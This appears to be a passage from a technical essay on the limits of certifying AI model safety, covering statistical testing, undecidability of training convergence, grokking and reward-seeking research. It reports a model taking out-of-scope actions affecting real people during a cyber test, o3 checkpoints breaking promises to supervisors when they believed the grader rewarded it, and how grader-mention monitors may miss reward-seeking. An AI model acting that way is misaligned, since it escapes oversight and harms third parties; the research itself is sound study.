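If their best guess is right, it supports a claim about the models of July 2026, but gives much weaker support for the same claim about later models. Limited capability is a reason to consider a model safe, and that reason is likely to weaken with each new model. In June 2026, METR could not find an upper limit on Mythos 5's capability even with the hardest tasks it had. An insensitive test also weakens the forecast formula. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe one passes 90% of the time. If the two were equally likely at first, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe only from 50% to about 53%. Repeating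 the test may add almost no evidence, because whatever let an unsafe model pass once can let it pass every time.

### Requests that nobody has tried

A frozen model still meets new requests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and any test covers a tiny part of them. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that this makes a complete guarantee impossible even for fixed weights. The paper, from March 2026, presents a trilemma between three properties of a procedure that certifies systems as aligned:

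- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, over all possible inputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these but not all three, if the systems include very expressive neural networks and if, for every finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on those inputs but differ in alignment.

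One part of the argument is that checking a property of a ReLU network over a whole region of inputs is NP-hard, so no fast method works for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models aren't such systems, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

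The other part concerns evidence. Agarwal illustrates it with a model that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who never tries such an input can't tell the aligned model from the misaligned one. A tester who must never certify a misaligned model therefore has to reject both.

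This argument is sound for a tester who sees only outputs, but an evaluator who can read the weights sees at once that θ, the model's only weight, is 0.04. Agarwal's proof assumes that a fast procedure learns about a system only by trying inputs, although the paper's definition gives the procedure the system itself. In one of the paper's own experiments, Agarwal trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then used a method that tracks upper and lower limits through the layers. This method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square, each containing infinitely many inputs, without trying them one by one. For boxes covering 64% or more, the limits were too loose and the result was inconclusive.

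The argument from computation still supports the trilemma for properties that are NP-hard to check, but completeness requires certifying every aligned model. A developer needs to certify only one, and could choose one that is easier to check. Still, nobody has a way to certify a large language model over all harmful requests. In that situation, Agarwal advises that a safety claim should specify which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs or what error rate the remaining guarantee covers, and what falls outside it. A confidence sequence fits this description, since it replaces soundness with a known risk of error and covers only requests like those in the test.

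Tests can miss serious behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. If the chance was 9 in 43 on each run, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen no such actions about 31% of the time. The setting was unusual, and the same model behaved differently between runs without any further training.

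### Updates after release

Developers also fine-tune and update models after testing them, and people who download a model's weights can retrain it without telling anyone. Each change starts a new record. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem shows that no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether an update preserves its safety status, but a developer who tests each new version before release doesn't need that prediction.

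Over many updates, however, the risks of error add up. If 100 updates each produced an unacceptable model, and each test had a 1% chance of passing it, at least one would get through with a probability of 63%. The developer can avoid this by making the tests gradually stricter. For the kth update, let the risk of error be at most

0.05/(k(k + 1))

These risks add up to no more than 5% however many updates follow, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on add up to 1. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, the developer would need 368 refusals in a row for the first update and 1,216 for the hundredth. If every version has to pass before release, there is at least a 95% chance that no released version will fail on 1% or more of requests of the tested kind, even if the updates never end.

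This guarantee has no end date, even though each test is finite and the models may never converge. It holds because every change is tested before release, so it depends on the developer withholding versions that fail. Each test must also use new requests. If the developer trains a model on the test requests, or keeps adjusting it until it passes the same ones, a pass no longer shows how the model handles other requests.

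Testing before release also does not prevent harm during the tests. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts happened in cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the open internet.

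## Whether the undecidability results apply to real training runs

The proofs that training can be undecidable use a learner that waits for a program to halt, a network built around a Turing machine, or a game with up to 10^17 strategies. They don't cover a language model that learns from ordinary text with an ordinary optimizer. Even a proof that did might not matter in practice, because a developer cares about one particular run, on a finite machine, with a good deal of random noise. These points weaken the undecidability results, but they don't give the developer a way to certify convergence.

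### One run has a fixed answer

*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) distinguishes two senses of "undecidable". A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers all of them correctly. A single statement is undecidable relative to some axioms if they neither prove nor refute it. The halting problem is undecidable in the first sense. A single question cannot be, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly. "Will this model refuse the request at every step after 20,000?" is a single question, so the theorems rule out a universal certifier but not a proof about this run.

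That doesn't tell the developer which of the two programs is right. The two senses of undecidability are also connected. Poonen shows that if a family of questions is undecidable, any axioms that a program can list and that prove no wrong answers will leave infinitely many of the questions unsettled. If they left only finitely many, a program could store the answers to those and find the rest by searching through proofs, so the family would be decidable. Any undecidable family of training runs therefore includes infinitely many runs that can't be settled from the standard axioms of mathematics. But researchers designed the known families to be undecidable, and there is no particular reason to think that the developer's run belongs to one.

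The busy beaver project shows how people prove things about individual programs when no method works for all programs. Most of the programs that Blanchard and colleagues used to settle five-state machines search for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halted ones, and is never left when the machine follows its rules. A machine that starts in such a set never halts, even if its exact path is too complicated to follow.

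The equivalent for training would be a region of weights in which every model passes the test and which no update can leave. A single checkpoint inside that region would be enough to certify that all later checkpoints pass. The contraction argument is a special case in which the region is a ball around the limit. Finding such a region for a large language model would be far harder, because the evaluator has to prove that every set of weights in it passes the test and that no update from any of them leaves the region.

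This approach is hard to apply even to some very short programs. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. An evaluator who found that machine in the training code would have to settle the conjecture before certifying convergence.

### Finite machines repeat themselves

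Unlike a Turing machine, a real computer has limited memory. A machine with B bits of memory has at most 2^B possible states, so a deterministic computation either stops within 2^B steps or enters an endless loop. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) give this standard argument in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*.

Once a deterministic training run returns to an earlier state, it cycles through the same states forever. An evaluator can therefore train until a state repeats and then test every state in the cycle. Behaviour is eventually stable exactly when all of them pass, so eventual stability is decidable for any such run.

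A deterministic training run with 40 bits of state must repeat a state within 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) steps, which takes less than 13 days at a million steps per second. In a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the weights alone take up 16 billion bits, which raises the limit to 2^(16 billion) steps, or about 10^(4.8 billion). The full state is larger still, because it includes everything else that affects later updates, such as the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. If the learning rate depends on the step number, the state also includes a step counter, and a repeat is no longer guaranteed if that counter can grow without limit.

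Loops can also be short. If training repeats the same data with a fixed learning rate and one full pass leaves the whole state unchanged, every later pass will too. Rounding can cause this. In one common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. If every update were rounded away, two identical checkpoints of the full state would prove that training had stopped for good. But a model can't learn without updates, so developers usually keep a more precise copy of the weights to prevent this.

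The argument also assumes that the machine receives no outside input. If new text keeps arriving, the model can return to exactly the same weights, receive a different batch and move to weights it has not had before. The evaluator could instead ask whether the model would keep passing no matter what text arrived. That is also decidable, by checking every state that any series of batches could lead to, but the answer is almost certainly no, because enough examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests would teach the model to comply.

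If a program with unlimited memory writes the training text, the problem can become undecidable again even though the model is finite, because that program could switch from examples of refusals to examples of compliance when some other program halts.

### Decidable but too expensive

Waiting for a repeat would take far too long for a model of any realistic size, so the evaluator would need a faster method. Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a general one exists. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into it, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves any PSPACE-hard problem.

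It is often computationally hard to determine where a finite system ends up. In *On the Computational Complexity of Limit Cycles in Dynamical Systems*, Papadimitriou and Vishnoi (2015) consider a point that moves around a grid, one place at a time, according to a rule computed by a small circuit. The number of places can be exponential in the size of the circuit. The point must eventually enter a loop, but deciding whether a given place lies on a loop is PSPACE-complete, and so is finding any place that does.

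The same difficulty arises in gradient descent. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, study training that goes through a fixed list of examples in the same order again and again, updating the weights after each one. They prove that a suitable list makes the weights carry out any computation in PSPACE:

1. Each weight stands for one bit of a circuit. A weight of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means that training has not computed the bit yet.
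2. Short series of examples act as logic gates. One such series, for instance, reads two weights and sets a third to −1 if both are +1, and to +1 otherwise.
3. One pass through the data evaluates the whole circuit. The last examples in the list copy the circuit's output back to its input, so the next pass applies the circuit again.
4. The first weight stays at 0 until the circuit produces a chosen output, and then becomes positive.

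Deciding whether the first weight ever becomes positive is PSPACE-hard. Suppose each pass through the data runs a circuit that adds 1 to a 40-bit number, starting from zero, and the first weight becomes positive when the output is forty 1s. The circuit needs only a few hundred gates, so the model needs only a few hundred weights. If a positive first weight counts as failure, the model fails only after about 1.1 trillion passes through the data.

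The undecidability result holds for the support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, and for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU activations. In the support vector machine, the weights get close to a fixed point while their small movements continue to carry out the computation. Chatziafratis and colleagues describe this as "nearly converging" from afar and astonishingly complex up close. A test with a wide margin at the fixed point would keep giving the same result, but a test that depended on the sign of a tiny weight might not.

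The proof requires someone to choose the examples and their order very carefully, and it doesn't show that ordinary text produces anything similar.

Even a single training step can be hard to compute if the arithmetic has to be exact. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) show in *Why ReLU?* that finding the sign of one entry of the gradient is probably intractable for deep networks whose activation functions are polynomials of degree 2 or more, such as squaring. This holds even if all the weights and inputs are fractions of modest length. Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, so after 30 layers a number can be about a billion times as long. Real chips avoid this by rounding. An evaluator who repeats a run with the same rounding can compute each step quickly, and the only difficulty left is the number of steps.

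### What noise destroys

Training is noisy, and even a little noise can break many of the known ways to simulate a Turing machine. A system with a few bounded coordinates can store an unlimited tape only by using more and more digits of those coordinates. If a coordinate is 0.31415926 and each digit stands for a symbol on the tape, noise of about 0.001 wipes out everything after the first few symbols.

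Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, study systems that move within a bounded region of a finite-dimensional space. At each step, the system follows a fixed computable rule and then jumps to a random point within a distance ε. They prove that, for almost every ε, a program can compute the system's possible long-run statistics to any accuracy, even though some of these systems have long-run statistics that no program can compute when the jumps are removed.

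These statistics give the share of time the system spends in each part of the region. If only one long-run pattern is possible and the rule is quick to compute, the time needed to compute them to an accuracy of α grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/α. For Gaussian noise and a sufficiently well-behaved rule, the computing time grows only as a power of the number of digits of accuracy, once the accuracy is finer than the noise.

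The path remains unpredictable. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas compare this to the situation of weather forecasters, who may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can describe the likely temperatures on a date next year. The developer might learn that the model will fail at 0.1% of steps in the long run, but a model that keeps failing at that rate is not eventually stable.

Gaussian noise usually rules out eventual stability, which makes the question easy to answer. At every step, the noise has some chance of carrying the weights to any part of the region. If the model fails the test in any part of nonzero size, then with probability 1 it will fail infinitely often. If the jumps have a limited size, however, the weights may enter an area they can't leave, and behaviour has settled if every model in that area passes.

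Noise also leaves a system with plenty of computing power. Braverman and colleagues (2019) measure a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one step to the next. For a number between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, this is roughly log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 10 bits when ε is 0.001. They postulate that a system with s bits of memory, even with unlimited time, can solve only problems that a computer can solve with some fixed power of s bits. If each of a billion weights could reliably hold 10 bits, the model would have 10 billion bits of memory. Noise would then make the problem decidable, as finite memory does, but solving it would still take a lot of computation.

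The long-run pattern may also take a very long time to appear. For a one-dimensional system with Gaussian noise, the paper's bound on this time grows like e^(1/ε²), which is about 10^43 steps when ε is 0.1.

Training noise differs from the noise in these theorems in two ways. Batches are chosen using a random seed, so the run is deterministic for an evaluator who has the seed. Developers also usually lower the learning rate during training, which shrinks the random movements of the weights, whereas the noise level ε in the theorems is fixed.

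### How statisticians judge convergence

Statisticians face a similar problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from complicated probability distributions. These methods run a random walk, called a chain, that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its probability. The chain's early positions depend on where it started, and the statistician has to decide from a finite run when this influence has faded.

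A standard check, R̂, compares several chains with different starting points. Its square is roughly 1 plus the variance of the chains' averages divided by the typical variance within a chain. According to *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), statisticians commonly accept values of R̂ below 1.01. If two chains stay around −5 and two around 5, each with a variance of 1, R̂ is about 5.9, so the chains clearly haven't converged. But if all four stay around 5, R̂ is close to 1 and the check passes, although the chains have missed half of the distribution.

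*MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) gives an example in which two diagnostics pass after 20,000 steps per chain even though every chain has missed the distribution's left-hand peak. The paper also proves that no finite collection of such checks can certify convergence. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for one class of methods, where accurate and inaccurate simulations can both pass a check based only on the output. The statistician in these cases sees only the simulation's output, just as an auditor with a table of results sees only those results.

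Some extra knowledge can help. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews rules for when to stop drawing independent samples to estimate an average, including some that require a known bound on how often extreme values occur. However, successive checkpoints, like successive positions of a chain, are not independent.

An evaluator who has the program may still have no efficient way to judge convergence. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) considers an evaluator who has a Markov chain's full rule, given as a circuit that computes the next position from the current one and some random bits. The measure of convergence is the largest difference between the probabilities that the chain's current and long-run distributions assign to the same event. The evaluator must answer "yes" if this difference is small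 at step t, and "no" if it is still large at a later step ct. If neither condition holds, either answer is acceptable.

The difficulty depends on what the evaluator knows and how long the chain may take:

| What the evaluator knows | Difficulty of the problem |
|---|---|
| The starting point, and a bound on the convergence time | SZK-hard |
| A bound on the convergence time, but the chain may start anywhere | coNP-hard |
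| No bound, and t may be exponentially large | PSPACE-complete |

SZK (statistical zero knowledge) contains problems whose answers a powerful prover can demonstrate to a checker without revealing anything else. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in each class have no fast algorithm.

The SZK result holds even when the evaluator is allowed a wide margin for error. Suppose t is 1,000 and the evaluator knows the chain converges within a million steps. By the formula in the theorem, the hard problems include distinguishing a chain whose difference is below 1/8 at step 1,000 from one whose difference is still above 3/8 at step 71,000.

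The evaluator could run the chain for the full million steps. The known bound works like a modulus of convergence, and the theorem applies only if the evaluator wants to stop sooner. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that statisticians have no useful bound in most applications. Developers of language models are worse off, because statisticians at least design their chains to converge to a known distribution.

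### Real numbers and rounding

Uncomputability can also arise because real numbers can have infinitely many digits. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) examines two kinds of failure that result. In a Type 1 failure, no algorithm solves the problem for every input. Suppose a score can be any real number and the pass mark is 0.95. If a program has read 0.9499999, the 9s might continue forever, which would make the score exactly 0.95 and a pass. The program may never be able to determine whether the score is a pass, however many digits it reads. The paper proves that no program can sort real inputs into classes without error if two of the classes come arbitrarily close to each other.

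In a Type 2 failure, a solution exists but no learning algorithm can always find it from data. The paper shows that no algorithm can always recover, from examples of a network's outputs, a network that computes exactly the same function. The proof uses pairs of networks whose outputs are almost identical but whose weights must be far apart. A computable learner has to respond to almost identical data with almost identical weights, so it must be wrong about at least one network in each pair.

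Both theorems apply only when exact answers are required, and neither is about whether training converges. The learning problem becomes solvable if the developer accepts a small error on the training data. Quantisation, which restricts all numbers to a fixed grid, removes further obstacles. If the weights and data are whole numbers, an algorithm can go through all possible networks until it finds one that fits the training data exactly. Any classification of a bounded grid is also computable, because a program could store the answer for every point. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the program would have to store about 10^1,888 answers, so this too is possible only in principle.

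If a problem with real numbers isn't computable, no algorithm can determine for every input whether its quantised version is close to the original. This hardly affects the developer's verdicts, because a share of 100 replies is already a whole number of hundredths rather than a rounded real number.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues apply their results to the European Union's law on AI in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (2024). They treat computations with guaranteed accuracy as a precondition for trustworthy AI, and conclude that in some settings digital hardware may be unable to meet requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation. But they call their notion of trustworthiness "rather strict" and stress that the result depends on how one describes the task. Their conclusion therefore matters only if the law demands provable correctness on a problem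 with real numbers. Where such proofs aren't available, the 2025 paper says that weaker measures, such as statistical testing, must suffice.

### What survives for an ordinary run

If a developer has the code, data and seed for a run that will end at step 1 million, any claim about the verdicts up to that step is decidable, because the developer can finish the run and test every checkpoint. If the same process continued forever on a finite machine, eventual stability would also be decidable, but in the worst case only after an impractically large number of steps. The developer's practical obstacle is therefore the lack of a faster method than running the training. The hardness results make a fast method for every run unlikely, but they don't rule out one that works for typical text and random starting weights.

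The fact that computers are finite helps the auditor even less. If two deterministic machines have at most N states each and give the same first 2N verdicts, they give the same verdicts forever. An auditor who knew N could therefore, in principle, get a certificate from test results alone. But for the model with a billion weights, N is at least 10 to the power of 4.8 billion, and the auditor has 20 results. The argument about continuations therefore holds for any number of tests that people could carry out.

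The counter with a few hundred weights shows that plain gradient descent can delay a change for more than a trillion passes. The proofs don't establish how often anything similar happens in training on ordinary text, which only records of actual runs can show.

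## How often behaviour changes after it appears settled

A late change is a change in behaviour after a long run of checkpoints where it looked constant. A developer whose model has passed at fifteen checkpoints in a row would want to know how often such models later fail, but no published study seems to have counted this directly. Most of the known late changes come from small networks that researchers trained far longer than usual. The evidence on language models comes from public pretraining checkpoints and a few comparisons between stages of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

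### Grokking

The best-known late change is an improvement. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, where the answer to x ÷ y is the number from 0 to 96 that, when multiplied by y and divided by 97, leaves a remainder of x. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries and had to predict the rest.

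Power and colleagues trained a network on half the entries in a modular division table. Within 1,000 steps, it got nearly all of those entries right. On the other half, it showed very little progress until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1 million. They called this delayed jump "grokking". Someone who tested the network on the unseen entries every 1,000 steps would have seen about a hundred results in a row at or near chance level (about 1%), and could easily have concluded that it would never learn to divide. The same mistake would be more serious if the ability were dangerous.

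The loss on the half of the data not used for training was a sign that the network hadn't settled. It rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell, while accuracy stayed flat for most of that time. But a rising loss normally means that a network is getting worse at new examples, so an evaluator would probably have expected decline rather than improvement.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the network trained on 25–30% of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical delay by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the delay five to eight times as long. With much more data, the scores on the training and held-out entries tended to rise together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network didn't learn the pattern in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.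 The flat curve doesn't show whether it needed more steps or would never have succeeded.

Later work showed that grokking depends on the set-up as well as the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They found that training loss was high only when the weights were smallest overall, while test loss was low only when the weights were of intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but do badly on new examples until its weights shrink. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removed 0.001% per step and nothing else affected the weights, they would take about 208,000 steps to shrink to an eighth of their size. In that case, a developer could predict the delay from the training settings.

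Shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without weight decay while their weights keep growing. Prieto and Barsbey (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors can prevent grokking in such networks. Training keeps widening the gap between the right answer's score and the other scores. In common 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score exceeds that of a single alternative by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0. Errors of this kind can stop learning. When Prieto and Barsbey changed the calculation to avoid them, the networks grokked without weight decay. A plateau can therefore be an effect of the arithmetic, and a developer who resumes training with different software might end the plateau by accident.

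### A collapse after the peak

Late deterioration matters more to a developer who wants a good result to last. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 others. The network had three layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and its starting weights were eight times the usual size. It fitted the training images perfectly by step 100,000. Its accuracy on the test images then rose, peaked at about step 1 million, and had fallen to 0.5 by step 10 million. Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout the fall, so the decline was not visible in the training results.

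Prakash and Martin looked for a warning in the weights instead. From each layer's weights, one can calculate eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In trained networks, the frequency of large eigenvalues falls roughly as λ^(−α), where λ is their size. Doubling the size makes them eight times as rare if α is 3 but only about twice as rare if α is 1.1, so when α is low, a few very strong directions can dominate the layer. The theory behind the measure treats α = 2 as ideal and lower values as a sign that the layer has fitted its training data too closely.

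The second measure counts "correlation traps". The researchers shuffle all the numbers in a layer's table, which destroys any pattern the layer has learned, and compare the shuffled table's eigenvalues with those of a random table. A trap is an eigenvalue far larger than the random table would produce. They also repeated the experiment with a little weight decay, and the accuracy dipped slightly after its peak, then stayed close to the peak.

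| | About step 100,000 | About step 1 million | About step 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α, no weight decay | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps in first layer, no weight decay | 0 | 1 | 7.5 (average) |
| Traps in first layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The traps would have caused a false alarm, because they also appeared in the run that didn't collapse. α was a better signal, since it fell well below 2 in the run that collapsed and levelled off near 2 in the other. The share of inactive units, a measure other researchers had proposed, changed direction slightly around the peak in both runs, so it couldn't show which one would collapse.

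Success on one network with two settings doesn't establish an error rate. A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), reports a collapse in the same kind of digit network and in a network that learned modular addition. α again fell below 2 in at least one layer of the digit network, but it rose above 2 in the addition network. An evaluator who knew only the earlier result would have watched for a fall and missed the collapse in the addition network.

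Both settings also differ greatly from language model training. The digit network trained on each of its 1,000 images 2 million times, in batches of 200, whereas language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once. A small amount of weight decay, which is routine in language model training, kept the digit network near its peak for the rest of the experiment.

### Whether language models grok during pretraining

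Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining, briefly trained each to follow instructions, and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They found no equivalent of the sudden jump seen in the arithmetic networks, where most answers became right at about the same time. The model's overall scores were usually unstable early in training and improved more steadily later.

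They did find what they call local grokking. They counted a training text as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and close to its final value. They matched groups of memorised texts with groups of similar benchmark questions. In the four mathematics pairs they show, the model's answers improved sharply some time after the loss on the matching text had levelled off. The delay was longer for text memorised later.

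The study's choice of questions makes it hard to tell how common this is. It concentrated on questions that the model got right at some checkpoint and at every later one, and grouped them by the checkpoint at which this run of correct answers began. The model therefore got every question in the checkpoint 6 group wrong at checkpoint 5 and right from checkpoint 6 on, so part of the sharp improvement comes from the grouping. Even a model that guessed at random on questions with four options would get about 5% of them wrong at checkpoint 8 and right at checkpoints 9 and 10. The selection also leaves out questions that the model answered correctly for a while and then got wrong, which are the ones a developer would most want to count.

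Measurements of the model's internal workings are more promising. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Li and colleagues recorded which experts the model used in each layer for each text. While the loss on memorised texts stayed flat, the model's choices of experts became more similar from one text to another and more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with the benchmark scores and take almost no computation.

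However, a strong correlation across ten checkpoints from one run is weak evidence that the choice of experts can predict a late change, because almost any two quantities that rise throughout training will correlate. The numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares, for example, have a correlation of 0.97. A better test would use the choice of experts at one checkpoint to forecast behaviour at the next, both in runs where behaviour changes and in runs where it stays the same. The definition of memorised text also limits prediction, because it refers to the final checkpoint, which an evaluator doesn't have during training.

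### Runs that stay steady

The best evidence against frequent late changes comes from public collections of checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, giving ten runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes. It compares the runs' benchmark results, internal representations and weight changes during training, and concludes that training was largely stable, with some exceptions.

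Results like this give a developer a record of what happened in other runs of the same kind, which a single run can't provide. If 50 similar runs had shown no late change, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such runs have one, provided the runs were independent and the new run was like them. But *PolyPythias* reports exceptions, and its fifty runs, at five model sizes, don't cover fifty different ways of training a model. The evidence is strongest for another run of the same design, and it applies only to the same stage of training, since the OLMo-2 model's flat score jumped after midtraining.

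An average can also stay steady while individual answers change. If a model loses 50 correct answers on a 1,000-question benchmark between two checkpoints and gains 50 others, its score stays the same. The developer with the nerve agent request cares about a single behaviour, and a model could stop refusing that request without visibly changing its average refusal rate. A stable benchmark score is therefore much weaker evidence about any particular request than about typical behaviour.

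Seeds can also disagree in other kinds of training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a chat model with 2 billion weights 60 times, using reinforcement learning in which the model scored its own answers from 0 to 9. Every run started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Zhong tested each run on 62 other prompts every 50 steps for 600 steps. The original model always identified itself correctly and denied having feelings. The trained models ended up very different from one another. One claimed to be the "Guardian Angel of China", and others produced strings of hyphenated words.

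Zhong describes this as a toy project, and many of the models that claimed to have feelings also answered "yes" to almost anything. The set-up had no outside standard to keep the models from drifting, so it probably overstates how much ordinary runs diverge. Still, it shows that runs with the same starting model, prompts and prompt order can end differently. In such cases, the results of other runs are of little use for predicting the next one.

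### When the behaviour stays the same but the reason changes

A fixed test can miss a change in why a model behaves as it does. Suppose one model keeps promises because its developers want it to, and another because it expects its grader to reward honesty. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both get the same results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell them apart, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

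One study used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made pairs of copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted tasks finished at all costs. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the task.

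The results for an early and a late checkpoint were as follows:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was therefore far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify official reports, showed the same pattern. The late copy that believed the grader was honest broke its promise less often than either early copy, so someone who tested only that late copy could have thought training had made the model more honest.

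Højmark and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair among a grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's side over each of the other authorities rose during training. Its preferences changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learned more from the documents. The researchers found that none of the other explanations they examined adequately accounted for the rise.

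The rise doesn't yet count as a late change in the sense that matters to the developer, because four checkpoints are too few to distinguish a gradual drift from a long plateau followed by a jump. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. All four checkpoints came from one run without safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 behaves.

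The effect may also not carry over to other models. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a smaller replication on Olmo 3, which compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. OpenAI and the Olmo team trained their models differently, so both results could be right. At present, the evidence that the tendency grows comes from one large run.

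A model's written reasoning might not have revealed the change. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of their transcripts, even though they had responded quite differently to the invented documents. Earlier work on other tests had found that reasoning about graders increased during the same run. A monitor that counts mentions of graders might therefore show a trend on one set of tasks and almost none on another.

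### How a rare trait can spread

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour late in training even when nothing abrupt happens. Suppose a model shows an unwanted trait in one reply in a million, and each training step multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.001. After 5,000 steps, the trait appears in about 1 reply in 7,000. It reaches 1% of replies after about 9,200 steps and 99% after about 18,400.

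A developer who tests 100 replies every 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of seeing no example of the trait in the first eight tests. The ninth might also show none, and a few tests later the trait would be common, even though the pressure on the model was the same throughout. The logarithm of the model's exact probability of showing the trait would rise in an almost straight line from the start. Measuring that probability would give the developer thousands of steps of warning, but the developer would need to know which trait to measure.

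Researchers have started to study which traits are likely to spread in this way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team hopes to measure these pressures to test arguments about them that have so far been mostly qualitative.

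More varied training may favour reward-seeking. Suppose training covers 100 types of task equally often. A trick that works on only one type earns a reward on at most 1% of attempts, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. With only one type of task, the trick would be just as useful and might be easier to learn. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to become dominant, and the relationship is approximately a power law.

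The developer can use such a prediction to choose what to test, but not to estimate when a trait will become common. For that, the developer would need to know how common the trait is now and how strongly each stage of training favours it. A new set of tasks could suddenly change how strongly training favours the trait.

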